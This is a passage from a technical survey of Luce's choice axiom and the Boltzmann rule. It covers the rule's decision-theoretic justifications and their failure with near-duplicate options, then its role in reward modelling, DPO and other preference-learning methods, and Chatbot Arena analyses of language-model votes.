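- If she sometimes chooses x from menu T, and x is also on a smaller menu S, then P(x, S) = P(x, T) / P(S, T).

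The second condition is the rule for conditional probabilities, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi made the basis of a theory of probability in 1955. Together, the conditions describe a person who finds the best options on the menu and breaks any tie among them by the Luce rule.

The choice axiom implies the weak axiom because of part (i), P(x, T) = P(S, T) × P(x, S). If the chooser sometimes picks something in S from the larger menu T, P(S, T) is positive, so P(x, T) and P(x, S) are either both positive or both zero. She therefore accepts the same options in S from both menus.

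The theorem makes Luce's comparison with Arrow's principle precise, but it gives less support to the claim that rationality requires the axiom. In the two-stage account, someone who takes coffee three times as often as tea considers them equally good, and the ratio of 3 to 1 only describes how she breaks the tie. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that past experiences and mental associations may influence how she breaks it. If she has some chance of choosing each option on every menu, as Luce's main theorem assumes, she satisfies the weak axiom automatically. Only the second condition then restricts her choices, and in this case it is the choice axiom itself.

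According to a well-known argument, rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability because someone whose beliefs break them can be open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, apply a similar test to choice probabilities. The probabilities pass exactly when we could produce them by randomly drawing, on each occasion, a chooser who always picks the same option from a given menu and satisfies a version of the weak axiom. The choice axiom is stricter because it also requires the probabilities to follow the conditional-probability rule.

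Suppose Debreu's music lover is in the mood for Debussy on 60% of occasions and Beethoven on the other 40%, and has no lasting preference between the two conductors' recordings of Beethoven. The listener has a consistent ranking on each occasion, so the choice probabilities pass the Dutch-book test. They still violate the choice axiom, because the listener chooses Debussy 60% of the time whether one or both Beethoven recordings are available.

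### Maximum entropy and the cost of precision

A different argument uses the *entropy* of a person's choice probabilities, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which measures how random the choices are. It is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best available. Many sets of probabilities meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the tolerance itself.

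To find it, we maximize entropy while holding the average reward fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1. If β is the multiplier on the reward condition, setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + β r(x) = constant

so p(x) is proportional to e^(βr(x)), where r(x) is the reward from x. This is the *Boltzmann rule*, which is the Luce rule with a value of e^(βr(x)).

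Suppose coffee, tea and juice give rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the tolerance is 0.5, so the average reward must be 1.5. The solution is to choose them with probabilities 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, so the odds of coffee over tea are 2.3 to 1. When the juice runs out, choosing coffee and tea with probability 0.5 each already gives an average of 1.5. The odds fall to even, which violates the choice axiom. A fixed tolerance produces the right formula on each menu, but β can change from one menu to the next.

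To obtain the axiom, we have to keep β constant, for instance by applying a fixed penalty to each unit of precision. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) gives the example of packing for a trip, where checking the suitcase again makes it less likely that something is missing but takes time and effort. In the model, the penalty is a factor F times the amount by which a person reduces the entropy of her choices below its maximum. Maximizing the average reward minus this penalty gives probabilities proportional to e^(r(x)/F).

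If F is the same on every menu, the model reduces to the Luce rule. If F doubles when the menu changes, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. Steverson and his co-authors think the cost can vary, since it is harder to find the right shirt in a drawer of similar ones than to pack the only laptop in the house. When the cost varies, their model can violate regularity and produce the compromise effect. A person can therefore balance costs and benefits perfectly and still violate the choice axiom.

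The maximum-entropy argument is also more about prediction than about rational choice. It gives an observer who knows only the rewards and the tolerance a reason to predict these probabilities, but it gives the person herself no reason to randomize, because she would do better by taking coffee every time. Steverson and colleagues do give her a reason, but only by assuming that precision reduces her net reward and that entropy measures the reduction.

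### Choosing what to find out

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), trace mistakes to a lack of information. Their chooser has prior beliefs about the value of each option but does not know it exactly, and she can investigate before choosing. She may ask any questions, but doing so lowers her utility by λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of her beliefs, which is roughly a fixed amount for each yes-or-no question.

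Let p₀(x) be the average probability that she chooses x, taken over all the payoffs she thinks possible, and let p(x) be the probability when the actual payoffs are r. Each extra bit of probability on x earns r(x), but it costs more the further p(x) moves from p₀(x). At the best strategy,

r(x) − λ log(p(x) / p₀(x))

is the same for every option, which gives

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/λ) / Σ p₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ)

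This is the Boltzmann rule with an extra weight p₀(x) on each option. If her prior beliefs lead her to choose one option four times as often as another on average, she still chooses it with odds of 4 to 1 when the two turn out to be equally valuable. If the options are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing she knows beforehand distinguishes them, the weights are equal and the plain Boltzmann rule follows.

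The weights also depend on the menu, so this chooser can violate regularity. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a train that is better than driving only when there are no engineering works. She thinks the line is so rarely clear that she never checks the timetable and always drives. If she gains a third option that is excellent when there are works and terrible when there are none, checking becomes worthwhile, and when she learns that the line is clear, she takes the train. Adding the third option has raised the train's probability above zero. This is impossible in a random utility model, yet her choices are optimal given the effort of checking.

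### Averages of smaller menus

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition called *path independence*. If a person splits a large menu into two parts, chooses from each, and then chooses between the two winners, her final choice must be the same however she splits the menu. This is a natural requirement for someone who always picks the best option, but later work showed that no continuous rule for average choices can satisfy it.

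Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2017), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, weaken the condition to *partial path independence*, the straight-line property of averages that they had suggested as a test of the Luce rule. When a menu is split in two, the average for the whole menu must lie on the line between the averages for the two parts, but its position on that line may depend on what each part contains. They prove that average choices come from a continuous Luce rule exactly when the averages satisfy this condition and a limited form of continuity, and every option has some weight in the average.

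Suppose a shop sells three snack packs. Pack A has 2 pieces of fruit and 2 biscuits, B has 6 and 2, and C has 2 and 6. For a customer whose values for the packs are 5, 3 and 2, the average purchases are:

| Menu | Fruit | Biscuits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| A, C | 2.00 | 3.14 |
| B, C | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| A, B, C | 3.20 | 2.80 |

The averages for the pairs determine the average for all three packs. The three-pack average must lie on the line from A to the average of B and C, and on the line from B to the average of A and C. These lines cross only at 3.2 pieces of fruit and 2.8 biscuits. The general proof uses this idea to work up from small menus to large ones.

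Ahn and colleagues also argue that the condition is reasonable in itself, by comparing it with a rule for beliefs. If someone doesn't yet know whether she will get her news from television or a newspaper, her belief should lie between the beliefs she would hold after learning that it was one or the other. This reasoning is sound for beliefs, but applying it to choice requires treating a smaller menu as the news that her choice from the full menu is among the smaller menu's options, which again assumes that choices follow conditional probabilities.

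### The 2026 axioms for entropy-regularized policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn reward over time. Many such programs choose by the Boltzmann rule and maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. The bonus conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a lottery is worth only the average utility of its outcomes.

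Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Expected utility applies to random events in the environment, while separate axioms apply when the program itself selects an action. Each action has a score, q, which is the total reward the program can expect after taking it. The axioms for choice are:

- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their scores.
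- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

The Boltzmann rule follows from the first axiom and the first half of the third. Let ψ(d) be the odds between two actions whose scores differ by d. By the product rule, ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are e^(βd) with β > 0. Pitis uses the other axioms to prove that the menu's value is (1/β) log Σ e^(βq), which equals the average score plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

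With β = 1 and values of 5, 3 and 2 for coffee, tea and juice, the menu is worth log 10, or 2.30. The average utility of the chosen drink accounts for 1.27 of this, and the entropy bonus for 1.03. Without coffee, the menu is worth log 5, or 1.61. The loss of 0.69 gives the probability of choosing coffee, 1 − e^(−0.69), or one half.

Pitis intends these axioms as rules for what a program should do. They are appealing in practice because a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the odds between the rest. But the first axiom already contains the constant-ratio property, so the theorem gives no reason why a rational chooser would accept that property. Pitis acknowledges that the result replaces the question "why this formula?" with "why these axioms?", and that it does not explain why being able to choose is valuable in itself. The axioms also do not determine β, and with only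 two actions they allow rules other than the Boltzmann rule.

### When a record contains only some menus

Choice data from only a few menus may be unable to reveal a violation of the Luce rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show when this happens, using their condition that the product of choice probabilities around any cycle of options must be the same in both directions.

They build the values directly from the record. They assign one option a value of 1 and every other option the product of the odds along any chain of menus that leads from it to the first. Two chains between the same options form a circle, and the condition guarantees that both give the same value. Chains through a menu exclude options that a person never chooses from it.

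If the record contains no circles, every possible set of choices fits the Luce rule. This is a problem for a common experimental plan called a *star design*, which compares one reference option with each of the others. Suppose an experiment offers coffee against tea, coffee against juice, and coffee against cocoa. Whatever the results, we can set coffee's value at 1 and use the odds to assign the other values. The rule then predicts exact choice probabilities for every other menu of these drinks, even though nothing in the record has tested the rule. Adding the menu {tea, juice} creates a circle and makes a test possible.

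If no chain of menus links two options, as with the drinks and cars in the earlier example, we can't use the record to predict a choice between them.

For Debreu's listener, the full menu and one pair are enough to show the violation. The probability of Debussy on the full menu times that of Beethoven on the pair is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Swapping the two composers gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

### Why near-duplicates break each derivation

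Pitis regards the number of separate derivations of the Boltzmann rule as evidence of its importance. The derivations are less independent than they appear, because in their basic form they all assume that the options on a menu are distinct and differ only in how good they are. Near-duplicates violate that assumption. It seems reasonable for Debreu's listener to keep choosing Debussy 60% of the time after a near-duplicate of the other option is added.

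Of the conditions in the revealed-preference theorem, this example violates the one about conditional probabilities. Suppose all three recordings are available, and we learn only that the listener did not choose conductor F. The probability of Debussy rises from 0.6 to 0.75, because a listener in a Beethoven mood might well have chosen F. If F's recording is missing from the menu, a listener in that mood takes K's, and the probability of Debussy stays at 0.6. The weak axiom does not require removing an option to have the same effect as learning that someone did not choose it.

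The entropy arguments fail because they count every item on the menu as a separate outcome. If a car, a red bus and a blue bus are equally good, entropy is highest when the traveller takes each a third of the time. Even if the penalty for precision varies with the menu, options with equal rewards still have equal probabilities. If we measured entropy over "car" and "bus" instead, the traveller would drive half the time, but then we would need a reason to group the buses.

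Partial path independence fails too. Snack packs A and B have values of 5 and 3. If a third pack almost identical to B were added, a customer who treated it as another B would still buy about 3.5 pieces of fruit on average. The Luce rule raises the average to 4.2, however small the difference between B and the new pack. Ahn and colleagues recognise this jump, which is why they had to limit their continuity condition.

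The first premise of the 2026 axioms, that odds depend only on scores, is the one to reject. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. The formula for the value of a menu has a similar flaw. With β = 1, ten copies of an action are worth 2.3 more than one copy, although they offer nothing new.

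The costly-information argument holds up best, because only its assumption of exchangeable options fails. Matějka and McKay prove that if a person knows beforehand that two options have the same payoff, she treats them as one. Suppose a train always pays 0.5, a bus is equally likely to be fast and pay 1 or slow and pay 0, and λ is 0.4. When the bus is fast, she takes it 78% of the time. If there are two buses that she knows to be equally fast, she still takes a bus 78% of the time when both are fast, whereas the plain rule would predict 87%. If she knows instead that exactly one of the buses is fast, she never takes the train and concentrates on finding out which bus it is.

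This partly meets Debreu's demand for a rule, set in advance, about which options to merge. But the rule depends on what the chooser already knows, and observers rarely have a record of that. It also explains little about the choices of a listener who knows all three recordings well. With nothing left to find out, Matějka and McKay's chooser would always take the best recording, and the theory does not predict how she would break a tie.

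A defender of the axiom can still say that, once we have merged duplicates, it is a rational rule for options that differ in ways the chooser cares about. This is a narrower claim than Luce's "canon", and the difficult cases depend on how we measure similarity. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes a measure for neural networks that choose from a list of options. It discounts options that the network represents similarly, without anyone having to group them beforehand. The method guarantees that adding a copy leaves the other choices unchanged only if the network represents the copy and the original identically.

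## How the rule entered machine learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2026

A reinforcement learning program needs a reward to maximize, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. A programmer can reward points in a video game, but a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer is much harder to write. People can often recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer when they see one, so machine-learning researchers ask them to compare two attempts and use the Luce rule for menus of two to turn the comparisons into rewards.

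### Comparisons of short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this approach work with large neural networks. Their program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equally good, or said she could not compare them. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to score behaviour so that the scores predicted her answers, while the program learned to get high scores from it.

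The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores, an advantage Bradley had seen in taste tests. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The Atari results were mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of one game. These experiments are now history, but their model of human choice became standard:

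P(clip 1 over clip 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards over each clip. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the formula follows the Bradley-Terry model and is a special case of the "Luce-Shephard choice rule", misspelling Shepard's name. They cited a 2005 reprint of Luce's book for the formula but did not discuss his axiom. They also cited Shepard's 1957 paper on confusion between stimuli and compared rewards with Elo ratings in chess.

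"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a slightly modified formula in its program. It assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changed the probability of choosing a clip from P to 0.05 + 0.9 × P. The paper's reason was that the original formula's error rate shrinks to zero as the difference between two clips grows, while people still make some mistakes.

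This adjustment breaks the product rule. Suppose the formula gives clip A a 95% chance against B, and B a 95% chance against C. After the adjustment, both odds are about 9.5 to 1, so the product rule requires about 91 to 1 for A over C. The adjusted model gives only about 18 to 1, and its odds can never exceed 19 to 1.

### From the Luce rule to a training loss

When researchers train language models on human preferences, the options are usually two answers to the same prompt. The standard training loss follows from the Luce rule in three steps.

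1. Set each answer's value in the Luce rule to the exponential of its reward, v = e^r:

   P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

2. Reward now takes the place of utility in the Bradley-Terry model, so the probability is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

   P(A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the person actually chose:

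   loss = −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. This is maximum likelihood, the method Zermelo used to rate chess players.

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first answer and 1.31 if she chooses the second. In both cases, training raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the other's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 if she chooses the first answer and 0.73 if she chooses the second.

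Zermelo gave each player a separate strength, so he could not rate someone who had never played. A reward model calculates the reward from the text of the prompt and the answer, much as McFadden calculated utility from minutes and dollars. It can therefore score answers that nobody has compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which the reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

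### What comparisons reveal about rewards

Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, but doubling them makes the choice more predictable:

| Rewards | Difference | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 12 and 11 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a recipe written for another scores 1, the higher score does not mean that the poem is the better answer.

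The scale of the rewards depends on how much noise we assume in people's choices. A more general formula multiplies the difference in reward by a *rationality constant*, β. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always chooses the better answer. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers cannot estimate β from choices unless they already know some of the rewards. The usual formula sets β to 1.

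Even the direction of the scale is an assumption, because someone who tries to choose the better answer makes the same choices as someone with the opposite tastes who tries to choose the worse one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second explanation of the choices.

The added constant can matter once a program starts acting on the rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a program that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest route. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the program gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal forever. But if we compare two clips of three steps each, the change raises both totals by 6, so we cannot tell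 the two reward functions apart from such comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues made every run of a task the same length because, they said, ending a run when the robot fell over would have given the program a hint about its task. This also avoided the problem with the constant. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often use runs of fixed length.

### What the theorem does not supply

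Luce's theorem starts with choice probabilities that satisfy his axiom and gives each option a positive value. Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so if "reward" is only a name for that other number, writing v = e^r assumes nothing new. In practice, researchers expect more from a reward, and they rely on assumptions that do not come from Luce:

- The logarithm of value is linear in a reward that has some independent meaning, such as money or a total that a program should maximize.
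- One level of noise fits all comparisons and all people.
- The reward measures what people are actually judging.

If the reward r is an amount in dollars and v = e^r, a person chooses $2 over $1 with probability 0.73, and $102 over $101 with the same probability. If value were instead proportional to money, those probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.502. Both versions satisfy the choice axiom, so we can decide between them only with evidence about people.

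The sizes of the rewards matter most when outcomes are uncertain. In another of Knox's examples, a program can choose a safe option with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. It should gamble if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A person who always chose the better outcome would prefer the prize to the safe option and the safe option to the loss in both cases, so one could not tell from her choices whether the prize is worth 9 or 11.

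Inconsistent choices carry information about the size of a difference in reward, but the estimate depends on the curve used to relate reward to choice probability. If a person chooses one option over a rival 75% of the time and another option over the same rival 99% of the time, the logistic function makes the second difference in reward 4.2 times the first. Thurstone's normal curve makes it 3.4 times. Comparisons between two options can rarely distinguish these curves, as Luce knew in 1959.

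### Summed reward or regret

Christiano's model scores a clip by the total reward earned during it. Knox and colleagues argue that people also notice where a clip begins and ends. Suppose a delivery van loses $1 for every step and starts four steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. The van loses $2 in both clips, so Christiano's model gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first.

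The alternative model scores each clip by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The van's cheapest route from its starting point to the destination costs $4. The first clip costs $2 and leaves two steps to go, for a total of $4, so its regret is 0. The second costs $2 and leaves six steps, for a total of $8, so its regret is 4. Under the same logistic function, a person should prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

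To test the two models, they taught online participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 at its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and each road surface had its own cost. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The next table gives each model's average loss on comparisons it had not seen, and the typical probability it gave to the actual answer, which is e raised to minus the loss:

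| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither did much better than guessing. The researchers then learned reward functions from the comparisons and used them to control the van. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had also collected some comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, the van drove worse under that model than if it had moved at random.

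Both models use the Luce rule, so the experiment tests only which quantity belongs in the exponent. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task with no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if we treat the end of the answer as the end of the task. The choice between the models therefore matters more for robots, or for single turns in a long conversation, than for one-off answers.

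### Pairs, rankings and larger menus

The standard loss uses only pairs, so it relies on the product rule but not on the rest of the choice axiom. The colleague who picks among three drinks by comparing two at random, and then comparing the winner with the third, violates the axiom. A reward model could still fit her choices between pairs perfectly. Training a language model on the rewards requires only the scores, so a developer doesn't need to predict how people would choose from larger menus.

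Modeling rankings requires more of Luce's theory than modeling pairs. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett-Luce model gives the ranking in that order a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The first factor is the probability of choosing the highest-reward answer from all three, which the loss on pairs doesn't use. Predicting how often people would pick an answer from a list of four also requires the Luce rule for menus of more than two options.

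Kaufmann and colleagues give Luce's axiom as one reason for the model's popularity, but they describe the axiom as requiring that the probability of choosing an option not depend on the other options. That requirement would be too strong, because under the Luce rule, adding a fourth answer to a set of three lowers the probability of each of the original three, and only the odds between them stay the same.

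### Direct preference optimization

After training a reward model, developers usually train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They also apply a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version, the *reference model*. Rafailov and colleagues developed *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

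1. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model produces answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model does. Training maximizes the average of

   r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

   where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best probabilities are

   π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

   where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1.

2. Solve this equation for the reward:

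   r(y) = λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + λ log Z

3. Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the usual loss gives

   loss = −log logistic(λ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − λ log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

This loss contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Take three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and set λ to 1:

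| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Trained model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The last column recovers the rewards except for a constant of 1.55, which is log Z. The comparisons cannot determine that constant, so DPO loses nothing by dropping it.

Formulas of Luce's type appear twice here, with different meanings. In the loss, the logistic function describes how people choose between two answers. In step 1, the exponential describes how the trained model spreads probability over all possible answers, and it comes from the penalty, not from a theory of human choice. It has the same form as Matějka and McKay's rule for a person who finds information costly, with the reference model in place of that person's average choices. The cancellation in step 3 doesn't depend on the choice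 axiom either, and would work with Thurstone's Case V, which also depends only on the difference between two scores.

### Variants in current use

The Bradley-Terry model is still the usual starting point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) compares seven methods of training language models on preferences and lists four of them, including DPO, as based on it. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite. Zermelo's method has the same problem with an unbeaten chess player. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO can overfit in such cases. Some of the other methods respond to this weakness. Identity preference optimization, for example, aims for a fixed difference between the two answers.

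Another variant, *simple preference optimization*, keeps the logistic function, but its output is no longer a probability. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes a loss that subtracts a fixed margin from the difference in reward. If the margin is 1 and two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 27% chance of beating the other, which adds up to only 54% even though one of them must win. Çağatan and Akgün derive the core of the method from a maximum-entropy argument, but they describe the margin and an adjustment for answer length as empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

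### Demonstrations and other behaviour

Researchers also use the Boltzmann rule to interpret what people do around robots. The rule makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βr). Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the paths she could have shown. When she switches a robot off, the options are stopping now and letting the robot continue, and her choice is evidence that stopping has the higher reward.

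The rule's names come from both psychology and statistical mechanics. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) start from Luce's axiom and set an option's value to e^r, where r is its reward. They call the result the *Luce-Shepard choice rule*, although Shepard's exponent was minus a distance, not a reward. When the options are paths of movement, they call it the Boltzmann model, after the distribution in statistical mechanics.

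To learn a reward from demonstrations, researchers have to apply the Luce rule to a large menu of options and guess what is on it. Suppose a person demonstrates a path with a reward of 2. Under the rule, she had a 73% chance of choosing it if the only alternative had a reward of 1, but a 21% chance if there were ten such alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the menu can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

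Paths also bring back Debreu's problem, because almost every path has near-duplicates. If one good path goes to the left of an obstacle and three similar ones go to the right, the Boltzmann rule gives the left path a probability of only 25%. Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction called LESS, which divides each path's value by its total similarity to all the paths on the menu, including itself:

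P(x) is proportional to e^(r(x)) / Σ s(x,y)

The similarity s(x,y) falls with the squared distance between the paths' features, as in Nosofsky's Gaussian curve. If the three right-hand paths are practically identical, each counts as a third of a path, and the left path's probability returns to 50%.

An online experiment tested the correction, LESS, by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle. In a control group of 40 people with one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. For the second group, the Boltzmann rule predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

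The evidence is weaker than it looks. Both predictions use the control group's 47.5% as if it were exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for that uncertainty, the difference from the Boltzmann prediction is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.08). Each person also chose only once, so the pattern could come from a mix of tastes among people who each follow the Luce rule, as with the commuters and the two buses.

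In a further experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The researchers could only use random samples of the possible paths, and they checked whether different samples led to the same conclusions about each person's preferences. LESS gave more consistent conclusions in two of the three tasks, though in one of those only when the samples were small. It gave less consistent conclusions when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. They did not know the true preferences, so they could not say which model was more accurate.

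### Varying the rationality constant

A single β for everyone treats all disagreement as the same kind of noise. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers who compared summaries for a 2020 experiment agreed 73% of the time. We would expect this figure if each researcher picked the better summary of every pair with probability 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, but also if 84% of them always preferred one summary and 16% always preferred the other. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of people in such a mixture, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

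Tan and colleagues object that the Boltzmann rule models errors as random noise, so it cannot account for systematic errors, such as the effect of how a question is worded. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

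Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next to reduce the influence of such mistakes. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice. The constant for that comparison is then

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1 and has its normal effect on training. A suspicious choice gets a β near 0 and has almost none.

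They tested the method on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, and simulated the human labels so that the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. Without training on these labels, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β, it did so only about 1.7% of the time, whatever constant they chose. With a varying β, it reached 67.6%.

If two answers start with equal rewards, each comparison raises its winner's reward in proportion to β. A fixed β fails because three biased choices then outweigh one correct choice. The correct answer can gain only if the β for its comparison is more than three times as large as the β for each of the others.

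The information that makes this possible comes from the judge, not from people's choices. The method worked very well for the kinds of bias the judge detected reliably, and hardly at all for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to decide which human preferences to discount risks being paternalistic.

Varying β also weakens the link to Luce. If we could choose a separate β for every pair, the model would fit any choice probabilities in which the higher-reward option won more than half the time, and the product rule would no longer restrict them. Horter's formula limits this freedom by tying each β to the judge's estimate.

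## Tests on preferences about language-model answers, 2023 to 2026

A reward model gives each answer a single number, on the assumption that these numbers describe how people choose between answers. The largest test of a similar assumption uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each language model a single score, which is a utility in Luce's sense, and ranks the language models by score.

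### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected a single score per model to predict votes poorly between closely related models, because earlier experiments with geometric figures and gambles had found that people tell similar options apart more reliably than such scores predict. Savage's example of the pony and two bicycles shows the same pattern.

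For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 votes against the 8-billion-parameter version, leaving out ties (odds of 1.83 to 1). The two models' results against other opponents imply that it should have won only 60.3% (odds of 1.52 to 1).

To measure this pattern across all the models, Bakshi and his co-authors added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula, where s is a model's score:

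log-odds of A over B = k × (s(A) − s(B))

They call k the *decisiveness* of a pair. If k is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

A separate k for every pair could fit almost any set of results. The researchers therefore used public names and documentation to sort the pairs into four types before looking at the votes. They then estimated one k for each type of related pair. Unrelated pairs have a k of 1 by definition.

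| Relation | Example | Pairs | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab, different generation | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

These estimates leave out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 other votes. The multiplier is larger when the relationship is closer. McFadden's nested logit model has the same form for choices between two options, with k equal to 1/(1 − σ), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a σ of 0.27.

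A simpler check gave almost the same result. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the two should be equal on average. The direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones for unrelated pairs, but 1.28 times for pairs of versions, 1.23 times for pairs of sizes and 1.10 times for pairs of models from the same lab.

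### Ties, timing and newer votes

How ties are counted matters most for versions of the same model. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When the researchers added ties to the statistical model as a third possible outcome, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two multipliers barely changed. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, reduced the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

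Timing does not seem to explain these multipliers. Arena shows a model often just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, so changes in the voters over time could distort the comparison. But when every model had a separate score for each week, the multipliers were still 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

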